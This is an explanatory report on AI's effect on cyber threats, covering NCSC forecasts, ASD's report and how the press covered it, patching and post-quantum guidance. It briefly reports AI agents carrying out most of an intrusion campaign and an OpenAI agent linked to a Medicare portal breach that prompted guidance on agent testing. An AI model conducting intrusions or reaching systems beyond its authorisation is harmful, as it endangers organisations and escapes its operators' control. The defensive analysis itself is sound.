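The NCSC had tried to predict this in its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The report uses the British government's standard scale, on which "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95% and "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%.

Several of the forecasts have held up. The NCSC thought AI would almost certainly make parts of an attack more efficient and shorten the time to exploit, which had already shrunk to days. It expected the most important change to come from AI that helps find and exploit flaws. It also expected AI to improve existing methods more than create new ones, which is what ASD concluded 17 months later.

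The NCSC's forecast about automation was less accurate. It judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said skilled people would still have to be involved. Six months later Anthropic reported that an AI agent had done most of the work for GTG-1002, although people still directed it. In November 2026 two models broke into a hardened network with no human help. The network was simulated, so the forecast hasn't strictly failed, and an event with a 30% probability isn't very surprising. But the NCSC clearly expected slower progress. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). AISI was surprised too, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027.

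The NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. That forecast has also held up poorly, since Anthropic's cases from 2026 include lone individuals running campaigns that once needed a team.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws, such as the PHP ones. AISI wrote in May that defenders had reported significant advances in discovering vulnerabilities with recent models. If a manufacturer finds and fixes a flaw before attackers find it, nobody can use it as a zero-day.

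Defenders also have a head start with the strongest systems. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer restrictions on hacking only to approved security users, and Anthropic studied its most capable model before making it widely available. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, defenders have about that long to look for flaws before anyone can download a model that is as good at finding them.

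Defenders also have the advantage of controlling the network an attacker must get through, including which machines face the internet and where to put alarms. According to LLM Wiki's account of British advice from March, this lets them "shape the battlefield", provided their basic protections are strong. But good design alone is not always enough. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices and still fell every time. It had no security team, however, and a team that notices an intruder partway through an attack may matter most.

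The main reply is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it on anyone's computer. xm4ch1ne cites figures from the security company Edgescan that put the average time to fix a serious flaw at roughly 48 to 76 days, with little improvement over the years. Claw Times, citing Edgescan's 2025 report, says companies with more than 1,000 employees never fix 45% of the vulnerabilities in their systems. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) says that in December the NCSC wanted organisations to patch within hours.

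Using AI to find more flaws in a product can protect customers who patch quickly but temporarily endanger those who patch slowly. Suppose a manufacturer uses AI to find ten flaws instead of one. The product becomes safer once customers install all ten patches. Until then, attackers can study each patch to locate the flaw it fixes, and AI helps them exploit it. A phone that updates itself overnight is exposed only briefly, but a hospital that needs 60 days to install the patches is exposed to ten flaws in the meantime.

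Whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends on the organisation. Those with automatic updates and a security team can gain a lot from AI, while those with old equipment and slow maintenance will probably lose. In 2025 the NCSC predicted this "digital divide" between systems that keep up with AI and a large number that don't. Nobody has measured the overall balance, but attackers have the advantage against organisations that take weeks to patch flaws that can be exploited in days.

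### The verdict on Marles's three words

The evidence partly supports the claim that AI makes attacks faster. Attackers exploit flaws much sooner than they did in 2018, and Anthropic has documented AI-assisted intrusions that took only hours. But most of the measured drop in the time attackers take to exploit flaws came before AI could have contributed much, and nobody has published a comparison of similar attacks with and without AI.

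Nobody has published the count of attacks needed to support the claim that AI has brought them to an unprecedented scale. Anthropic found small groups and individuals attacking many organisations at once, so a rise in the number of attacks is plausible, but neither its sample nor a few attacks on governments can show the total.

*Sophistication* is partly supported, with the strongest evidence of the three. Independent tests confirm that models can do skilled hacking, and Anthropic's cases show attackers using them for it. However, most of the hackers in Anthropic's 2025–26 sample still used AI mainly to prepare for attacks, and the most impressive test results came after Marles wrote his foreword.

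## How the press reported the warning

Most people who heard about the warning probably did so through a news agency. The version printed in the most countries seems to have been a story of about 330 words from the French agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). It opened with an "unprecedented" threat from AI as foreign governments "turn it loose" on computer networks and critical infrastructure. The Straits Times in Singapore published it at 11.30 am Sydney time. Deccan Chronicle in India, The Express Tribune in Pakistan and the South African news channel eNCA ran it later that day under the same headline, "Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat".

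### The word "unprecedented"

In the foreword, Marles used the word "unprecedented" for the scale, speed and sophistication with which attackers exploit vulnerabilities. The phrase was already in use among the Five Eyes agencies. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre had written in June of exploitation "at unprecedented speed and scale". On the report's main page, the Australian Signals Directorate wrote more mildly that AI was "rapidly transforming the cyber threat landscape".

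None of the passages that AFP, Xinhua and Martin quote from the report calls the threat itself unprecedented. AFP's punctuation also suggests that the report doesn't, because AFP put quotation marks around "unprecedented" but not "threat". A reporter who had found "unprecedented threat" in the text would surely have quoted both words.

The change is small, and AFP could defend it. If attackers are doing more damage, faster and more skilfully than ever, it is fair to say that they pose a greater threat than ever. But "unprecedented threat" can also mean a new kind of threat. ASD had ruled out that meaning when it wrote that AI had introduced no new cyber threats, and AFP left that sentence out. AFP's headline also omits the word "cyber", so someone who read only the headline could take it as a warning about AI in general.

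The Straits Times altered the wording again. It kept the quotation marks in its headline but dropped them from the page title, which search engines and browser tabs usually display. Its AI-generated summary of the story made a more serious change. AFP had written that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia "or its allies". The summary changed this to "Australia and allies", which turns a possibility into a claim that all three had targeted Australia.

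In Europe the word moved from the threat to the attacks. Euronews' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI-powered cyberattacks. Here’s what’s driving them* (2026), an explainer by Jonathan Benton, links to versions in twelve other languages. The Hungarian one, *Ausztrália „példátlan” MI-alapú kibertámadásokra figyelmeztet*, kept the quotation marks. Five others dropped them:

- French: *L’Australie alerte sur des cyberattaques inédites dopées à l’IA*
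- German: *Australien warnt vor beispiellosen KI-Cyberangriffen*
- Spanish: *Australia alerta de ciberataques sin precedentes por la IA*
- Portuguese: *Austrália alerta para ciberataques com IA sem precedentes*
- Italian: *Australia avverte*, with "senza precedenti" (without precedent) in the rest of the headline

All six translations went online within little more than two minutes of the English original, so they were either automatic or prepared in advance. Each headline still presents the claim as Australia's warning, so the missing quotation marks matter less than the French translation's use of "inédites". The word means "never seen before", so a French reader could easily think that AI had produced new kinds of attack.

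"Unprecedented cyberattacks" is nevertheless closer to the foreword than "unprecedented threat", since Marles was writing about what attackers do. The closest wording is in the caption to AFP's photograph on eNCA, which describes AI as helping states and criminals to attack "at an unprecedented scale". "Scale" is one of the nouns Marles used with "unprecedented".

### The minister or the agency

AFP attributed the "defining force" sentence to the report ("the report read") and the warning as a whole to Australia's cyber security agency. Xinhua and Martin both attributed the sentence to Marles, and Martin added that it came from the foreword.

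AFP's attribution is literally true, because the foreword is part of the report. But the story later quotes Marles telling reporters that "AI is here and it's real", so it appears to have two sources, an intelligence agency's finding and a minister who agrees with it, when both statements are the minister's. A finding by ASD would carry more weight, because the agency can draw on classified intelligence and has less reason than a politician to choose a memorable phrase. Marles presumably had ASD's advice when he wrote the foreword, and the agency is unlikely to have objected strongly to it, since it published the foreword with its own report. Even so, ASD's own chapters are more cautious than the sentence AFP attributed to the report.

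### One report, several stories

AFP's opening mentioned foreign governments but left out criminals. ASD had written that AI was helping criminals as well as state-sponsored hackers, and AFP reported this in its third paragraph. The opening also mentioned critical infrastructure, apparently based on a passage about state-sponsored hackers that AFP quoted later and that doesn't mention AI. By combining that passage with the statement about AI, AFP made it sound as though ASD had described states using AI against power and water systems.

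The figures are the weakest part of AFP's story. It refers to a "stark increase" in cyber security incidents, but the only number that follows is the 80% rise in ASD's warnings to other organisations. A reader would naturally conclude that incidents had risen by 80%. They rose by 21.6%, a figure AFP didn't give. The Express Tribune then put the 80% figure directly under the headline. It also linked AFP's words "cyber security incidents" to an article about the OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal, a breach that ASD's total for the year presumably leaves out.

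Several hours earlier, Australian Associated Press (AAP), the national news agency, had opened its story differently, saying that the greatest threats to national cyber security were outdated technology and a lack of basic digital skills, and that AI was making attacks worse. The Queenslander published the story at 3.37 am Sydney time, so AAP had probably seen the report in advance. AAP's main source was Bradshaw, who expected service outages to become normal. AAP didn't quote Marles or use the word "unprecedented".

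The two agencies also differ about timing. AFP described foreign governments as already using AI against their targets, whereas AAP wrote of an "impending wave" of AI attacks whose full effect would probably show up in the next annual report. AAP stated without qualification that AI tools had drastically increased criminals' speed, but it treated the technology as one more pressure on systems that were already easy to break into. This is closer to ASD's own emphasis, and more useful to someone who runs an office network in Australia. AFP writes for newspapers in countries where few readers care about the state of Australian servers, which probably explains much of the difference.

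Bradshaw's warning about outages changed in the specialist press. The headline of *Australia's Cyber Spy Chief* (Paganini, 2026), published on the website Security Affairs, included her advice to "expect more disruption". In the article's one-line description, ASD warns that AI will drive "more disruptive attacks". In AAP's account, however, Bradshaw expected outages both from attacks and from organisations taking systems offline to update them. People who read only the description would think that hackers would cause all the disruption.

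Xinhua, China's state news agency, wrote mostly about the figures. Its headline gave the 21% rise in incidents, and it quoted Marles on AI only after giving the totals for each group of victims. It did not mention ASD's remarks about hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea, or state-sponsored hackers of any kind. It described the attackers as unnamed "adversaries" who want money and information. The omission is weak evidence of censorship. Although a Chinese state agency has an obvious motive for leaving China out, AAP and Martin did not report the remark about the three countries either. Xinhua also gave the fullest account of the figures. For instance, it reported 40 extensive compromises, while AAP mentioned only the one that affected the federal government or critical infrastructure.

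Martin, writing for the cyber security news site The Record, led with ASD's use of declassified intelligence to warn organisations under attack. He turned to AI in the last part of his article, where he pointed out that ASD had published no data linking it to faster exploitation. He was the most careful of these reporters, but he also made one mistake. He wrote that ASD "saw 20% more attacks" than in the previous year, and then gave ASD's explanation that awareness and reporting had probably improved. Better reporting can raise only the number of attacks that ASD hears about.

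Press reports can also blame different culprits from one year to the next. In October 2025, The Nightly's *China bombarding Australia with cyber attacks, targeting work from home employees* covered the previous edition, in which incidents had risen by 11%, and stated that Chinese state-sponsored groups "drove the spike". That is doubtful, because denial-of-service incidents alone grew by about 150 that year, more than the total increase of about 120, and knocking a website offline is of little use to a spy. A year later, the incident total rose faster and AI was in the headlines. The total was not evidence of who or what was responsible in either year.

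### What most reports left out

The table compares the four news stories on points that would help a reader judge the warning.

| Point | The Straits Times (AFP) | Xinhua | The Queenslander (AAP) | Martin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI has brought no new kinds of threat | No | No | Partly: attackers' methods have largely stayed the same | Yes |
| Cybercrime reports did not rise | No | Yes | Gives the total without a comparison | No |
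| Better reporting may explain the rise in incidents | No | No | No | Yes |
| Size of the one-year rise in incidents | No | Yes | No, only the five-year rise | Yes |
| ASD gave no data linking AI to faster exploitation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Old technology is a major weakness | No | No | Yes | No |

The most damaging omission is ASD's view that better awareness and reporting had probably raised the number of incidents. Without it, readers who see a rise in incidents beside a warning about AI will tend to connect the two. Neither AFP nor Xinhua claimed that AI had caused the increase, but they gave no other explanation. ASD's explanation was only a few words long and would have fitted into even the shortest story.

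The flat number of cybercrime reports was easier to miss. Xinhua described the 82,000 reports as consistent with the year before, which is accurate enough for a fall of 3%. AAP converted the total into an alarming-sounding rate of one report every six minutes, but the previous year's 84,700 reports round to the same rate. The rounded figure would become seven minutes only if the total fell below about 81,000, some 4.5% less than the previous year.

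Newspapers had overlooked the flat numbers even before AI became the main subject. The Australia Today's *Australia faces rising cyber threats as report warns of growing attacks* presented the 2024–25 edition as evidence of "a surge in cybercrime", although ASD's count of cybercrime reports had fallen slightly that year too. Cybercrime itself may still have surged, since most victims never report it.

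Three of the four stories also repeated ASD's figure of an 80% rise in warnings without mentioning that it doesn't match the total in the previous edition. This percentage deserved more scrutiny than most because it was AFP's only figure for the year's activity, though a reporter with a few hours to cover a long document can't be expected to check every one.

The short reports still got much right. AFP quoted Marles's sentence in full in the fourth paragraph, so anyone who read that far could see what he had called unprecedented. It also reported that ASD saw great potential benefits in AI and had used AI tools to compile the report. Deccan Chronicle put both points just below its headline, which made the same AFP text look considerably less alarming than it did in Pakistan.

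EconoTimes wrote the most cautious headline, saying that AI "could" shorten the time needed to exploit flaws. This matched ASD's forecast better than any headline that used "unprecedented". AFP's story also included the best-supported part of the warning, which was Marles's advice to update computers and his remark that malicious actors were using AI to find vulnerabilities.

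## The advice given and what governments did by early December 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) advice in October was mostly familiar. On the report's main page, ASD asked everyone to review their privacy settings and turn on multi-factor authentication or passkeys. It also asked organisations to use AI in their own defence, and anyone who noticed suspicious activity or a vulnerability to report it. It published separate factsheets for individuals, businesses and critical infrastructure operators.

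On 17 November, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued a more urgent alert for organisations, *Vulnerabilities are moving quickly, so patch, protect, prevent*. ASD rated it critical, which it defines as the rating for a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting or soon will, but it named no vulnerability in the alert. It was reacting to the general pace of new vulnerabilities. The number reported publicly had grown by 30% in 2025–26, after growing by 28% the year before, and was about two-thirds higher than two years earlier. ASD told organisations to expect more frequent updates and less time to install them. It wrote that "automated and AI-enabled tools" had helped attackers move faster, but didn't separate the effect of AI from that of older kinds of automation.

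### Why the measures should work

Automatic updates are the simplest defence against a fast attacker, because nobody has to read the notice and find time to install the update. But they don't cover everything, and suppliers often run systems on a company's behalf, so ASD also advised companies to confirm that their suppliers can patch promptly.

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, often a code on a phone, so a stolen password is not enough. Eve, the criminal in the earlier phishing example, can get around it. Her false login page asks for the code too, and her software enters it on the real site before it expires. A passkey prevents this, however well an AI model wrote the email, because the victim's phone or computer holds a secret key that works only with the real site's address. Eve's best remaining option may be to ring the help desk, pretend to be an employee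 and ask to register a new phone.

Replacing legacy technology matters more as AI finds more flaws that no manufacturer will fix. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI*, a notice to organisations, lists replacement as a short-term step. A hospital whose expensive scanner works only with an old computer will probably need longer, but it can at least keep the computer off the internet until it can afford a new scanner.

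The advice to use AI for defence is newer and less specific. A model can read a network's logs overnight or work out which of fifty patches is urgent. If the company lets it, it can also act, for example by disconnecting a server that seems infected, but a mistake could then stop the payroll. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) tightened its advice on this point shortly before the report came out, according to its *ISM September 2026 changes* (2026). The Information Security Manual (ISM), ASD's detailed guide to protecting systems, used to recommend that AI applications flag actions the organisation had defined as risky, so that a person could approve them. It now recommends that they require approval before any "sensitive or high-impact" action.

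Human approval takes time, and one of the attackers in Anthropic's September report needed only about three hours to take over a company's cloud systems. A company can reduce the delay by deciding in advance that its AI may isolate a single laptop without approval but must ask before shutting down a network. Few Australian companies seem ready to respond quickly enough. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) cites research by Elastic, which sells security software, in which 14% of Australian firms said they could respond to AI-driven attacks "at machine speed".

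### Reports to ASD and calls from ASD

ASD wants victims to report attacks because one victim's evidence can protect others, as it did in the Akira case. A late report can help fewer people when attackers work faster.

Under the November 2024 law, what ASD calls the limited use obligation protects companies that report to it. If a clinic tells ASD that a thief copied its patient files from an unpatched server, ASD can use the information to help the clinic and warn others, but the privacy regulator can't use what the clinic told ASD to penalise the clinic. The regulator can still investigate and gather its own evidence, and the clinic must still make any report that another law requires. In the October report, as Martin quotes it, ASD said it does not share what victims provide without their "express consent".

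ASD's own warnings can also be hard to tell from scams. A stranger rings, claims to work for an intelligence agency, describes an emergency and asks the recipient to act quickly. Scammers use much the same script, and AI can now give them a convincing voice. Some British organisations have mistaken real warnings for scams, and ASD evidently expects similar doubts in Australia. Its advice to ring the hotline works only if recipients look up the number themselves, because a scammer could give them an accomplice's number.

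### A firm that meets the patching deadline

The Essential Eight, ASD's best-known advice for organisations, is a set of basic measures that includes patching, multi-factor authentication and limits on administrator accounts. In its patching guidance, revised since first publication, the Australian Signals Directorate (2011) recommends updating online services and internet-facing network equipment within two weeks, or within 48 hours if the manufacturer rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists. ASD expects attackers to have malicious code within 48 hours of a flaw in an online service becoming public, "sometimes within 24 hours".

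The short deadline predates the current concern about AI. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023) applied it to critical flaws at every level of the Essential Eight in November 2023, after assessing how long attackers took on average to exploit vulnerabilities. Almost three years later, ASD wrote that defenders sometimes have only hours.

Suppose a firm owns the box with the faulty login page from the earlier example. The manufacturer releases the patch at 9 am on 9 April. The firm follows ASD's guidance but always takes the full time allowed. In the last row of the table, the firm doesn't hear about the attacks on other users.

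| Manufacturer's rating | First attacks | Firm installs the patch | Time exposed to attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 9 am, 12 April | 9 am, 11 April | None |
| Critical | 3 pm, 9 April | 9 am, 11 April | 42 hours |
| Critical | 9 am, 2 April (zero-day) | 9 am, 11 April | 9 days |
| Not critical | 9 am, 12 April | 9 am, 23 April | 11 days |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule. The deadline falls to 48 hours once a working exploit exists, but the Australian Signals Directorate counts those hours from the patch's release. The shorter deadline passed on 11 April, the day before the first attack, so even a firm that heard about the attack immediately would have been late.

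Meeting the deadline is still worthwhile. Attackers generally exploited the flaws that ASD tracked in 2025–26 within two weeks, so a firm that takes the full two weeks to patch will often be too late, but one that patches in two days will be ahead of many attackers.

Limiting who can reach the box covers most of the remaining exposure. If the box accepts connections only from the firm's own laptops, an outsider can't send it the overlong username, however quickly a model writes the exploit. Manufacturers sometimes publish a workaround before the patch is ready, such as turning off the affected feature. The Australian Signals Directorate advises firms to use the workaround and then install the patch. It also wants them to deal with critical flaws even during change freezes, when a company avoids altering its systems. It accepts that worries about a patch breaking something are legitimate,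 but points out that many manufacturers test their patches thoroughly.

Multi-factor authentication would not stop this attack, because the box runs the hidden command before it checks who is logging in. It would help later, when the intruder tries a stolen password on another system. In the zero-day case, the firm also needs good logs so that somebody can check for intrusions before the patch. Patching on 11 April closes the hole but does not remove an intruder who got in on 2 April. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) describes the Essential Eight as a minimum that will not stop every threat.

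A shorter deadline would be of limited help because organisations already miss the ones they have. Edgescan put the average time to fix a serious flaw at 48 to 76 days, at least 24 times the 48 hours ASD allows for critical flaws. In June, iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days* linked the American change to growing threats from AI, but three days is still a day longer than ASD's limit.

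ASD has also begun to replace the Essential Eight. Cyber Daily's *ASD says it will retire the Essential Eight within next 2 years* (2026) reported the plan in June, and ASD launched the successor on 15 October. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD Essentials*, the first three chapters cover office IT, industrial control systems and cloud services. ASD will maintain both frameworks during the transition, and organisations must keep meeting their current regulatory obligations.

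The new framework sets out the results an organisation should achieve and gives it more freedom in how to achieve them. Each part of the organisation gets its own rating, so a firm can put more effort into the systems that attackers can reach most easily. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, warned that the framework would be only as good as the people applying it. The government's scheme has just over 400 registered security assessors, who mostly work for governments and big businesses. His objection is strongest for smaller companies. A 48-hour deadline is crude, but a company can check its own compliance without hiring an expert.

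### Essential services and shared warnings

In its release notice, the Australian Signals Directorate referred critical infrastructure operators to CI Fortify, its guidance on keeping essential services running. In technical guidance in July, it had advised operators to be ready to isolate systems for three months, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*.

For a water utility, isolation could mean disconnecting its pump control system from both the internet and the office network. Staff would then run the pumps on site, as the energy supplier in New South Wales could do when it lost remote contact with its plant for up to eight hours. Staying isolated for three months is much harder, because the utility would need spare parts, local copies of its software and enough people who know how to work without remote help from the manufacturer.

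Isolation is one of the few defences that doesn't depend on being faster than the attacker. An AI model that finds a new flaw in the pump controls can't exploit it without a way to reach them. But isolation doesn't remove malicious software an intruder has already installed, and ASD warns that state-sponsored hackers keep their access for use in a crisis, so a utility has to look for intruders before it disconnects. The Department of Home Affairs' *2025 Review* (2026), an assessment of the national cyber security strategy, cites an estimate that one catastrophic four-week incident could cost the economy A$35 billion, about 1.3% of GDP.

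The government already had a system for warning many organisations at once. The Department of Home Affairs reports that ASD's sharing platform has sent nearly 3 million indicators of compromise to 450 partner organisations. Their computers receive the indicators directly and can block a criminal's server almost immediately. But an indicator can be shared only after someone detects the first attack. Attackers can also make some indicators useless quickly by using AI agents to keep reworking their malicious software. The department has published an action plan for the strategy's next stage, partly in response to AI's effect on the speed and scale of attacks.

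When the October report came out, ASD was also urging a closer relationship with the companies that run frontier models, according to The Queenslander. These companies have information that ASD doesn't. OpenAI's records revealed the Medicare breach, and Anthropic found hackers by examining accounts on its own service. A closer relationship would make ASD more dependent on what the companies choose to tell it, unless the law requires them to report. On 10 November, Albanese promised mandatory safeguards, but the review he was responding to had set no start date for compulsory reporting.

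Two days later, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance on testing AI agents safely and reducing the risk of unauthorised access, a subject that closely matches the Medicare case. Australian organisations that build or test agents can use the guidance, but an American company testing its own model does not have to follow it. ASD also issued a new edition of the ISM on 3 December.

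### The cryptography announcement of 5 December

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online messages private and proves that a website is genuine. The companies wrote in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that each had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

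Britain's cyber security agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It saw no immediate threat, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

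In early December, the top item on the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) homepage was a blog post, *AI and the future of cryptography*, about what recent research meant for post-quantum cryptography and what organisations should do next. The homepage gives no date for the post, so either the companies' announcement or other research may have prompted it. On 2 December, ASD's American counterpart, the National Security Agency, urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum standards, according to The Record.

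The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD) existing timetable gives businesses until 2030 to prepare for attacks using quantum computers, as Capital Brief's *Cyber agency sets business deadline to prepare for post-quantum world hacks* reported when the 2024–25 edition came out. ASD chose that date because it warns that a future quantum computer could threaten the encryption that web applications use to identify users and protect data in transit. If a mathematical weakness can be used on ordinary computers, the expected arrival of quantum computers would be a poor guide to how long the old algorithms will last. The companies have not published enough for outsiders to judge whether it can.

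The remedy is the same in either case, because the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies have brought forward their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027, roughly three years before ASD's deadline. Most organisations would struggle to move that fast, because they have to find every product that uses the old algorithms, and many of those products belong to suppliers. For this reason, ASD was also advising organisations in early December to ask suppliers how ready they were.

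Waiting until 2030 is risky even if nobody can break the old algorithms today. A spy can record a clinic's encrypted traffic now and read it years later, when the patients' histories will still be sensitive. *Preparing for the post-quantum era of security*, a guide by the law firm Allens, advises organisations for similar reasons to start using post-quantum methods as soon as possible.

The new algorithms might not last either. Their security rests on problems that mathematicians consider difficult for both ordinary and quantum computers, and AI might find an easier way to solve one of them. The Australian Signals Directorate said in *Planning for post-quantum cryptography* (2025) that it would keep updating the ISM as researchers scrutinised the algorithms. An organisation replacing its cryptography now would therefore be wise to choose systems that let it change algorithms again.
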